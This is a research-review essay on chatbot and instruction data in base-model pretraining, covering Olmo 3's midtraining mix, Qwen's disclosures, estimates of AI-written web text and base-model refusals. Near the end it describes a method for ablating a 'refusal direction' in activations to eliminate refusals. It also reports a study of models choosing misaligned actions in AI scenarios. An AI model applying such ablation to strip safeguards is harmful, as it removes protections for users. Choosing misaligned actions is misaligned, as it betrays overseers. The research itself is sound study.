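No one seems to have published a measurement of how much quality classifiers raise the share of chatbot answers in a corpus. The closest evidence concerns exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, placed benchmark-like text in a large web corpus and compared how four classifiers ranked it. It concludes that the DataComp-LM classifier in particular raises the share of leaked test material. Chatbot answers probably resemble that classifier's examples of good pages even more than multiple-choice questions do, because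 language models wrote a large part of those examples.

Later projects have adopted this recipe. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses the DataComp-LM classifier and adds another, trained partly on synthetic data. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists DataComp-LM's synthetic instructions and Reddit answers among its examples of good text, along with textbook-style content written by a language model. FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, instead uses a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of 460,000 pages for educational value. The classifier discarded 92% of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's developers told Llama 3 to look for school-level teaching, so this filter is less likely to favor the question-and-answer form, though it could still favor prose that reads like a model's own.

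### Counting telltale phrases

*FineWeb*, Hugging Face's online account of the corpus it built, includes an early attempt to measure chatbot text by date. In each Common Crawl snapshot, the team counted seven expressions that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until snapshot 2023-14, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply.

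The timing makes ChatGPT the obvious cause, but the count can't be converted into a share of AI-written pages. As Hugging Face acknowledges, people use these expressions too, and plenty of chatbot text contains none of them. The expressions that chatbots favor also change from one model to the next. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, tracked a longer list of typical AI words on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The frequency of these words fell from 28.2 per 10,000 words in the second half of 2025 to 26.0 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of .com pages that an AI detector flagged rose from 6.6% to 9.4%.

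Searching for a narrower phrase gives very different results. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched two pretraining corpora and instruction-tuning data for "as an AI language model".

| Text | Size in tokens | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, collected before chatbots were common | 383 billion | 0 |
| Dolma v1.7, a later web corpus | 2.6 trillion | 0.28 |
| Instruction-tuning mix for OLMo 2 | about 0.65 billion | about 2,400–2,900 |

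These rates imply about 730 occurrences in all of Dolma and about 1,700 in a tuning set one four-thousandth its size, so most of a model's exposure to the phrase comes from tuning. But the phrase is a poor measure of how many answers were pasted, because it is the first thing a person would delete before posting one. Dolma v1.7 is also a stand-in for the corpus of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2's developers filtered their data with the DataComp-LM classifier, as *Gaperon* notes, so the rate in OLMo 2's corpus may be higher.

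### How much of the web machines write

Detectors use many more clues than a list of phrases. Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through Open Pangram, a model that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction solves this equation for p, the true share of AI text:

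flagged share = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Snapshots from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, were used to estimate the false-alarm rate, and texts of known origin were used to estimate the detection rate. The full model uses different error rates for different languages and kinds of page.

| Source | Pages | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
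| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | all languages | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English only | 32.8% |

The two figures for English pages of any age, 10% and 32.8%, differ partly because they have different denominators. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of all captures qualified. If every page that Bestvater and colleagues flagged was long enough, dropping the shorter pages would raise their 10% to about 17%. For the correction to account for the rest, the detector would have to miss about half of the AI text on English pages. That seems like a lot, so other differences in method probably contribute. The 35% figure is less representative because only 10% to 15% of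 pages carry a publication date, as Pew Research Center explains in its notes on method.

The level in 2024 matters more for DeepSeek-V3. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages containing AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies a share of about 11% in that month, just after the model's release. Earlier snapshots had lower shares, so the share in a corpus drawn from many years of crawls would probably have been well below 11%.

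Even with a perfect detector, both studies would measure something somewhat different from what premise 3 concerns. Both include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, and neither separates machine-written hotel descriptions from replies to users' requests. A hotel description may teach a model a chatbot's style, but it contains no instruction. A share of web pages also differs from a share of training tokens. AI text was most common on the least connected sites, at 27.5%, and least common on the most central ones, at 11.6%, so its share of the training data depends heavily on which sites a developer's filters favor.

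### Models that give the wrong name

Some chatbots claim to be another company's product, and people often take this as a sign that they trained on that product's output. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found such confusion in seven. They also collected earlier reports that Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say OpenAI had developed it, and that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed overlapping training data. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 deployed models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts, the models that misidentified themselves mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

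The Spartacus study attributes the confusion to hallucination because the confused models' outputs differed too much from those of the models they named. This is good evidence that the confused models aren't relabeled copies. They could still have been trained on copied text, since a model can learn the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from a web page and otherwise write differently from ChatGPT.

But the text need not have been in the pretraining corpus. All these tests used tuned models, and developers often tune on answers written by another company's chatbot. *Just Ask* itself suggests fine-tuning data as the source. A correct answer doesn't show what was in the corpus either, because a few tuning examples can teach a model its name regardless of its pretraining data. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easier to confuse about whether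 they were Claude than about whether they were each other. If scraped text were the main cause, one would expect Gemini to be easier to confuse about whether it was ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot.

Testing a base model avoids the problem of tuning data, and Šekrst did this with the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Asked directly about its inner life, the base model spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations. Prompts that began a story about a chatbot produced 74% of all the continuations in which it spoke as an AI. The rate at which the model described itself as an AI rose early in pretraining and then stayed flat over trillions of tokens, although Šekrst had expected the later corpus to keep raising it. Instruction tuning then made speaking as an AI the default. When Šekrst removed the chat template, the tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the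 base model did.

So a small amount of scraped chatbot text seems to have little effect on which speaker a small model writes as. This gives premise 3 only limited support, because a base model could learn to answer requests well without ever calling itself an AI, and V3-Base is hundreds of times larger than that model and was trained on more recent web pages.

### Removing the text and training again

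A direct test would pretrain one model on a recent corpus and another on the same corpus with chatbot text removed, then tune both on the same thousand examples. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest is Hugging Face's comparison of snapshots, for which the team trained two models with 1.8 billion weights on each of the 96 snapshots, using 27 billion tokens per model. Models trained on some of the latest snapshots, which have the most telltale phrases, got some of the best benchmark scores. The team concluded only that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm at this scale. Snapshots differ in many other ways, and the team could not explain why some were much better than others. The team also did not tune the models, so all the scores are at n = 0.

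Chatbot answers would be hard to remove accurately. A strict detector threshold would leave many of them in the corpus, while a loose one would also remove polished human prose, so the two models would differ in more than their exposure to chatbots. Randomly deleting the same number of human-written pages from the comparison corpus would control for size but not for this change in style. Developers can avoid detectors by using only text from before ChatGPT, but they then lose everything people have written since. They could also add known quantities of chatbot answers to a pre-ChatGPT corpus and measure S(D, n) at each level of exposure. DeepSeek's "significant number" could be compared with those levels if the company published a count.

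## Olmo 3: instruction data in the last stage of base training

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 added instruction data to base training on purpose, so Premise 3 is false for Olmo 3 Base too. But Ai2 also listed every source with its size, a count that is missing for DeepSeek-V3, so anyone can look up how far the data departs from ordinary text.

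*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training. The model first trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and similar material. Midtraining then uses a selected mix of 100 billion tokens. The final stage uses 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) to train the model to handle long documents. About two thirds of the text in that stage comes from the midtraining mix, so the instruction data in the mix keeps appearing until base training ends.

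### What the midtraining mix contains

The developers list 24 sources, which fall into a few groups.

| Material | Tokens (billions) | Documents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 tuning data | 1.1 | 1.45 |
| Flan | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 | 127.9 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| Synthetic Python code | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| Other code | 10.0 | 16.2 |
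| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4 | 25.0 |

The top four rows add up to 28.3 billion tokens, or 28% of the mix. They make up more than 60% of its documents, because many of the questions are very short.

Tulu 3 is the data in the mix that most resembles a chatbot's training data. Ai2 assembled it to tune earlier models, and the version in the mix includes examples that Ai2 had filtered out of the final tuning set. Its documents average about 760 tokens, almost the same as LIMA's examples, and it is more than 1,400 times the size of LIMA's tuning set in both documents and tokens. Tuning Olmo 3 Base on 1,000 examples therefore adds less than 0.1% to the requests and responses the model was already trained on from Tulu 3 alone.

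The other three groups are less like conversations. Flan consists of existing benchmark datasets fitted into instruction templates. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the synthetic questions by turning Reddit posts and comments into 101 million multiple-choice items, which average under 60 tokens each. A Qwen model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and Ai2 took a third set from Nemotron, an existing synthetic corpus. The reasoning traces, which record a model working through a problem before it answers, are much longer, at about 2,500 tokens each. Ai2 obtained many of them from other companies' models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini.

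The 28% figure depends on what one counts. If only Tulu qualifies as chat-like, the share is 1.1%. The 28% excludes the synthetic mathematics, some of which consists of problems with solutions. For one source, Ai2 generated 100 new problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and wrote programs that solve them. Counting all the synthetic mathematics would raise the share to 47.5%. The web pages may also contain chatbot text, since 5 billion tokens come from a crawl that Ai2 ran between September 2024 and June 2025.

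If the long-document stage draws evenly on the midtraining mix, the 7-billion-weight model trains on about 38 billion tokens from the top four groups, or 0.6% of the 6.05 trillion tokens in all of its base training. The long-document stage also adds papers into which the chat version of OLMo 2 inserted exercises, such as quizzes, flashcards and dialogues between a professor and a student. Ai2 reports that these papers total 8 billion tokens, but the exercises are only part of that.

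### How Ai2 chose the mix

Ettinger and colleagues say they included instruction data and reasoning traces to lay the groundwork for later training. Ai2's announcement of the models, *Olmo 3* (2025), adds that the traces "also enable RL [reinforcement learning] directly on the base model". So the developers wanted a base model that would respond well to tuning, and they tested candidate data with that in mind.

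The Olmo 3 team began with small trial runs called microanneals. In the standard version, they mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, annealed a checkpoint on the mixture, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Annealing improves a model's scores whatever the data, so comparing the new model only with the starting checkpoint would overstate the dataset's benefit. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources in 80 microanneals, some of which used the starting checkpoint as the baseline.

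Some of the data tested in the trials raised scores on some benchmarks but lowered them on others. Adding the Reddit questions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. In another pair of runs, adding two sets of reasoning traces raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval, a test of programming, from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7.

Such trials may also push a corpus towards the question-and-answer form. Ai2 tested five kinds of synthetic text from Nemotron. It kept the question-and-answer pairs and rejected the other four, including distilled passages and lists of knowledge, because they did worse than natural text. The benchmarks Ai2 used to decide consisted largely of questions. A developer who selects data by benchmark score can therefore end up with a lot of instruction-like text without intending to build an assistant.

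The team put promising datasets through integration tests, which were full annealing runs on 100-billion-token mixes. They ran five rounds and tested the resulting models before and after instruction tuning. Between the first round and the fifth, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 and the average after tuning rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Between rounds one and three, though, the base average gained a full point while the tuned average gained 0.1.

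In one integration test, the team trained on the third-round mix with and without the instruction data and reasoning traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The full mix did better in all six groups of tests. The average rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and the largest gain was in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7.

This effect is smaller than the one in Bilibili's comparison, probably because Ai2's reduced mix was still far from ordinary text. Ai2 kept the synthetic mathematics and the questions and answers, and removed only the instruction data and the traces. It removed these two together, so the test can't show which one helped. The published scores are for the untuned models, so this is another measurement at n = 0.

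### Hiding the chat markers

Ai2 also had to decide how to format the conversations. Its tuning data normally uses a chat template with special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries reserved for the template's markers. The team ran microanneals on the Tulu data in different formats, then evaluated the resulting base models.

| Format of the Tulu data | GSM8K | CruxEval (predicting what code does) |
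|---|---|---|
| No template or special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template written in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The model had learned to output the special tokens, which mostly disrupted the program that extracts answers for grading. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the model had forgotten how to do arithmetic. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the problem to tokens that hadn't appeared in pretraining. They removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines.

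Checking whether a base model produces chat markers unprompted is not a reliable way to tell whether it has trained on chat data. Olmo 3 Base trained on 1.45 million Tulu documents, but it probably wouldn't produce the markers, because Ai2 removed them from the data to prevent that. The requests and responses are still there, and given what Hewitt and colleagues found about the wording of markers, there is no obvious reason why using blank lines instead would prevent the model from learning to respond.

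Ai2 also searched the mix for text from any part of its benchmarks and deleted the matches, including more than 60,000 training examples for DROP, a reading test, from sources such as Flan. It had found all of GSM8K in its data too. Removing the leaks lowered some scores but raised the GSM8K score, apparently because the leaked copies used a different format from the test. The cleaned mix has little benchmark leakage but still contains plenty of instruction data, with questions, traces and instructions making up 28% of it.

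### Before annealing ends or only afterwards

Ai2's approach had a precedent in 2024, when *MiniCPM* examined whether a company with good tuning data should add it during annealing or save all of it for the tuning stage. Unlike Bilibili and Ai2, MiniCPM's developers compared the models after tuning.

They took checkpoints of two models, with 2.4 billion and 1.2 billion weights, from before annealing and trained two branches from each. One branch annealed on pretraining data only. The other annealed on a mix that also contained additional high-quality text and tuning data, including synthetic conversations from UltraChat. Both branches then went through the same instruction tuning. For the smaller model, they also trained a version that skipped the added data but was tuned for twice as long.

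| Model and annealing data | Tuning tokens | MMLU | C-Eval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4B, pretraining data only | 4 billion | 44.6 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 2.4B, tuning data mixed in | 4 billion | 50.9 | 52.6 | 42.3 | 30.4 |
| 1.2B, pretraining data only | 6 billion | 47.9 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 43.9 |
| 1.2B, pretraining data only | 12 billion | 47.9 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 43.9 |
| 1.2B, tuning data mixed in | 6 billion | 49.6 | 49.1 | 31.8 | 44.5 |

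Doubling the tuning data made almost no difference to the smaller model, while mixed annealing raised its score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam comparable to MMLU, by eight points. Mixed annealing improved every score for both models except the smaller model's on GSM8K, which fell slightly.

In the invented table of S(D, n), the values in the two columns are nearly equal after 50,000 tuning examples. In these runs, the gap was still wide after 4 billion tokens of tuning, more than 5,000 times the size of LIMA's set. More tuning doesn't always make up for a difference in the base model, at least on exams. The cause of the difference is less clear, because the special mix contained better ordinary text as well as tuning data, and better text alone could account for part of the gain in exam scores. The experiment is also weak evidence about small tuning sets, because every branch received billions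 of tokens.

### Why late data can count for more

If 0.6% of the training tokens can noticeably change a model, a plausible reason is that they come late in training, and the learning rate is part of the explanation. In *MiniCPM*'s measurements, the weights changed most before annealing, the stage when the learning rate is lowered, but the loss hardly fell. During annealing, the weights changed less and the loss fell quickly. Successive gradients, which determine the direction of each weight update, also became more similar. A reasonable interpretation is that large steps keep overshooting, so much of the movement cancels out, while smaller steps let the model fit the current data more closely.

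*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that lowering the learning rate only over the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, made a set of mathematical web text 28 times as data-efficient. Placing data in the annealing phase also beat ordinary fine-tuning by a factor of 9.9 for code, 6.4 for mathematics and 2.77 for Flan.

Li and colleagues at Bilibili saw a similar interaction between the learning-rate schedule and curated text such as books and papers. Raising the share of curated text over the final tenth of training gave the best result under a schedule that held the learning rate constant and then lowered it. Under a schedule that lowered the rate gradually from early on, the same change made the average score slightly worse. The team suspects that the model needs time to adapt to new data and that the gradual schedule had already made the learning rate too low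 for this.

Forgetting is the other part of the explanation. Many developers use an optimizer called AdamW, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step before adding the new update:

new weights = (1 − λαₜ) × old weights − αₜuₜ

Here αₜ is the learning rate at step t, λ sets the strength of the shrinking, and uₜ is the update direction computed from the current batch and recent ones. The amount of uₜ that survives in the final weights is

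αₜ × (1 − λαₜ₊₁) × (1 − λαₜ₊₂) × … , up to the last step

Bilibili used a λ of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0005, so each later step removed 0.005% of what an earlier one had contributed. About 37% was left after 20,000 steps, or 80 billion tokens, and less than 1% after 400 billion tokens. Later general text renews most of what the model learned from general text early on. But a set of conversations that appears only once, early in a run of several trillion tokens, can largely fade, while the same set in the last 100 billion tokens has much less time to do so.

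The end of training may not be the best place for high-quality data, because the formula's first factor, the learning rate, is close to zero in the last steps, so they barely change the model. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this by measuring a finished model's loss on its training data, in the order it had seen the data. The researchers then retrained models with the same high-quality data inserted into a different tenth of training each time. The data helped most when inserted where the finished model's loss had been lowest. Under some learning-rate schedules, this point came well before the end. According to the paper, this can explain why Meta's largest Llama 3 model (405B) did not improve on GSM8K when Meta annealed it on GSM8K's training problems.

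### Evidence on behavior

Most of these experiments measured loss or exam scores. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead tested which actions a model chooses. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. To test a model, they gave it a scenario, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

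An ordinary base model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained on 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI systems, spread throughout base training. The team then used less than a tenth as much synthetic text, about 500 million tokens, either during midtraining only or in a short extra run after it. This changed the base models even more.

The pattern was less clear after the models were tuned on 2.15 million conversations and then given preference training. The model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the extra run. Adding the documents late therefore had a stronger effect on the base model but no advantage in the finished assistant.

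The experiment also changed concentration along with timing, so both could have contributed to the larger effect. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text when the team spread them out and half of the text in the extra run. They also describe how an AI behaves, while instruction data shows an assistant answering. The result makes it plausible that adding instruction data late in training would change a base model's behavior more than adding the same amount earlier, but the experiment didn't test instruction data.

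Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) tested this in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* and found almost no effect. They trained models with up to one billion weights on 128 billion tokens, mostly from the web corpus C4. In one version, 5% of the text in the last third of training, roughly 2 billion tokens, came from Flan. They then tuned the models on LIMA's examples and measured the loss on similar text. For the largest model, the loss was 3.316 both with and without Flan.

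This is close to comparing S(ordinary text, 1,000) with S(ordinary text plus instruction data, 1,000), which is the comparison that the claim about small tuning sets depends on. The two were equal. If the result held generally, the failure of premise 3 would matter much less than the size of the contamination suggests.

There are good reasons to doubt that it holds generally. Loss measures how well a model predicts LIMA's answers, and two models with the same loss can differ in how often they follow requests. Flan is also quite unlike LIMA. Liu and colleagues found that midtraining helps most when its data resembles the later tuning data more closely than web text does, as code did for a programming task. Tulu's conversations are probably much closer to LIMA's examples than Flan's templates are. The null result is therefore good evidence about Olmo 3's 5.0 billion Flan tokens and weaker evidence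 about its 1.1 billion Tulu tokens, which most resemble a chatbot's output.

Liu and colleagues' results also complicate the case for late placement. They varied when code entered the mix and how large its share was. A high share worked well if the code came early, but a late start called for a lower share, and raising the share could not make up for starting too late. They agree that timing can matter more than the amount of data, but in their runs starting earlier was often better. Code may need a longer period of training than a style of answering does.

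Data added late in training isn't necessarily easier to detect either. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. On the OLMo 2 models, one of the best methods scored 0.59 for pretraining text, 0.78 for midtraining text and 0.67 for tuning data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the difference to curated mathematics, which is easy to detect, and find no effect of the training stage itself. They had to leave Flan out of the benchmark.

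### Good training or a misleading name

Many developers would say that this is good base training. The mix with instruction data and traces beat the mix without them in every group of tests, including tests that have nothing to do with chatting. Over all of midtraining, the 7-billion-weight model's mathematics average rose from 23.5 to 59.8 and its MMLU score from 62.3 to 66.9. Developers have always chosen the training data for their base models, as Meta did for LLaMA. A company building an assistant has little reason to accept a worse base model just to keep instruction data out of it.

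Adding instruction data to the last stage of base training is now common enough that researchers do it for convenience. For example, Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into the midtraining of all their models, including the baseline, so that the models would be familiar with the test format.

But the word "base" can mislead when people use it to compare models or draw conclusions about pretraining. Bilibili released two untuned models of the same size and design, one trained with instruction data and one without. The model with instruction data averaged 69.93 on four English tests, ahead of Llama 2 13B at 66.61. The model without it averaged 52.99, well behind Llama 2 7B at 60.31. A reader who saw only the higher score might credit Bilibili's architecture or web data with an advantage that came largely from the instruction data.

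The same confusion can affect claims about what base models can do by nature. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, writes that the team used reinforcement learning on the base model as a core source of feedback when choosing midtraining mixes. He adds that people now see the ability to learn this way as a "largely innate" capability of the base model. It may be innate to Olmo 3 Base as released, but the team selected data partly to produce it, and Ai2 wrote in its announcement that the reasoning traces made it possible. When developers test for an ability and add data to improve it, that ability is poor evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

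Ai2 released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It excluded training problems that had appeared in base training, so the model can't simply recall the answers. But the base model was still trained on 8.3 billion tokens of reasoning traces, which contain more than three million step-by-step examples. Lambert presents this as an opportunity, because the traces are public and researchers can study how they affect later behavior.

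There is a strong case for the practice when the goal is to build useful models, but researchers who want to measure S(ordinary text, n) need weights from before the instruction data was added. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* recommends that developers release both the weights and the optimizer state from before annealing, because they make a better starting point for further training. Ai2 has published Olmo 3's weights from before midtraining, but most companies that release a "base" model do not publish theirs.

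## Qwen: base models that answer questions before any tuning

In 2023, two years before Ai2 released Olmo 3, the Chinese company Alibaba disclosed that it had included instruction data in the pretraining of its Qwen models. Unlike Ai2, it did not say how much. This matters because many researchers start from Qwen's base models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that most early attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero used Qwen2.5. Several tests by outsiders also show that Qwen's base models act like assistants before any tuning.

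### What Alibaba has disclosed

In the *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) report adding "high-quality instruction data" to their pretraining corpus of up to 3 trillion tokens because earlier studies had found that pretraining on instructions helped with many tasks. They deleted any instruction sample that shared a 13-gram (13 consecutive words or tokens) with the test sets they reported on. This removes copied test questions but not reworded ones. They don't say where the instruction data came from, how much there was or when in pretraining the model saw it.

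Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they included multi-task instruction data in pretraining, as in previous Qwen models, to improve the base model's ability to follow instructions and learn from examples in a prompt. They also had existing Qwen models write some of the pretraining data. They define base models as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences", a definition a model can meet after training on any number of instructions.

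*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) no longer mentions instruction data in its pretraining section, but it describes synthetic text from Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, two models Alibaba had already tuned as assistants. Alibaba filtered this text with reward models, which score answers for quality. It also added training data from two specialist model families, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder.

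The mathematics data is one example of this text. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes using Qwen2-72B-Instruct to extract and refine question-and-answer pairs from existing documents and to write new pairs. The first version of the corpus held 700 billion tokens. The second held more than a trillion, including further synthetic text from a tuned mathematics model. The Qwen2.5-Math base models started from Qwen2.5's base models and trained on this second version. Questions paired with a chatbot's answers are instruction data, even if Alibaba has stopped using that phrase.

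Qwen3's corpus of 36 trillion tokens was twice as large as Qwen2.5's. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5 models generated "trillions" of those tokens, including textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code. Two trillion tokens would be 5.6% of the corpus. Alibaba gives no breakdown by type, but if a hypothetical 1% of those two trillion were instructions, they would come to 20 billion tokens, about 18 times the Tulu data in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. The report also says that Alibaba raised the share of synthetic text in a second stage of about 5 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate faster during that stage.

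| Model | Corpus (trillions of tokens) | Instruction data in pretraining | Text written by Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2023) | up to 3 | yes, no amount | not mentioned |
| Qwen2 (2024) | 7 | yes, no amount | yes, no amount |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 18 | not mentioned | yes, no amount |
| Qwen2.5-Math (2024) | over 1, on top of Qwen2.5's | question-and-answer pairs, no amount | yes, no amount |
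| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 | yes, no amount | "trillions" of tokens |

By Alibaba's account, the corpora for all these models, including Qwen2.5, contain text written by a tuned model, which isn't ordinary text, so premise 3 is false for them. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the corpora differ from ordinary text.

### Bare questions

Liu and colleagues tested whether base models answer a question or just continue the text. They gave six models 500 problems from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini classify each response as one or the other, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They posed each problem in three ways: inside the R1 template, the conversational prompt that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero; inside Qwen's chat template, with an instruction to reason step by step; and as a bare question.

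The three Qwen2.5 models answered every question given without a template. Llama 3.1 8B and two DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

They then measured the accuracy of the two smaller Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

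| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Researchers usually give a base model a few worked examples to show what should follow a question. Here the larger model scored 60% higher without them, and it also did better without Qwen's own template. The score of zero under the R1 template probably reflects trouble with the output format as well as the mathematics, as with the zero Ai2 got on GSM8K when it trained on special tokens.

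Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba joined questions and answers into single passages and pretrained on them as plain text. A bare question would then look like the first half of a training document, and the base model would already be partly tuned. Alibaba's description of its question-and-answer pairs fits this hypothesis, but Alibaba doesn't say how it formatted them. The low scores with the Qwen template are further evidence for plain text, because the template should have helped a model pretrained on many conversations in it.

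Using only mathematics questions weakens the test, though. Alibaba used MATH's training problems to tune its mathematics models, and the pretraining corpus also included exam questions. A model that has seen a problem followed by its solution can produce the solution by continuing the text. GPT-4o-mini would count that solution as an answer, but producing it wouldn't show that the model would respond to a request for a cover letter. The result therefore supports a claim about mathematics problems better than one about assistants in general.

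Prompts also affect how much reinforcement learning seems to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B under each of the three prompts, and with a suitable set of questions it reached about 40% every time. That is about five times its starting score of 7.9% with the R1 template, but only about a fifth higher than its starting score of 33.1% with the bare question. Much of the larger gain is the model recovering from a prompt that suited it badly.

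*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes Qwen2.5's ability to follow instructions and reflect on its own reasoning to heavy use of synthetic data in pretraining. This is plausible for instruction following but less so for reflection. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base also wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its steps before any reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data. Chatbot answers on crawled pages might have contributed, but the behavior could also come from human writing, since people also stop to correct themselves.

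### Refusals

Testing refusals avoids the problem that a model may already be familiar with the mathematics questions. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones on average. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%.

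The researchers also examined whether base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. They averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, over 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and took the difference:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Adding a multiple of r to the activations makes a model refuse more. To block refusals, they removed the part of each activation x that points along r:

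x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1

Adding r raised the base models' refusal rate to over 88%. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma. A direction computed from the chat model also worked in the base model, so tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed in these two base models.

Readers objected that these were not base models. One pointed to Alibaba's statements about instruction data and synthetic text in Qwen2 and suspected that Qwen1.5 was similar. Yang and colleagues' remark that Qwen2 resembled "previous Qwen models" in this respect supports the suspicion. Google had also filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce unsafe content. A model trained on fewer examples of harmful compliance could be more likely to continue a harmful request with a refusal, even without added instruction data.

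Kissane and colleagues replied that LLaMA appears to be a pure base model, and listed the lack of information about Qwen and Gemma as a limitation. LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests even though nearly all its training text predates ChatGPT. They also acknowledged an earlier study that found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT too. Someone in the same discussion reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model pretrained on the Pile, refused 13% of the harmful requests, though Šekrst found no instance of "as an AI language model" in the Pile. Adding a description of a helpful and polite assistant to the prompt raised Pythia's refusal rate to 100%, although many of the refusals were claims of incompetence.

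One objector withdrew the original comment after considering LLaMA's refusals, but still found it plausible that filtered and synthetic corpora explain much of why newer base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently. Another reader offered a simpler explanation for refusals in general, that human assistants often refuse harmful instructions. If so, a prompt that labels the next speaker "Assistant" would be enough to produce some refusals.

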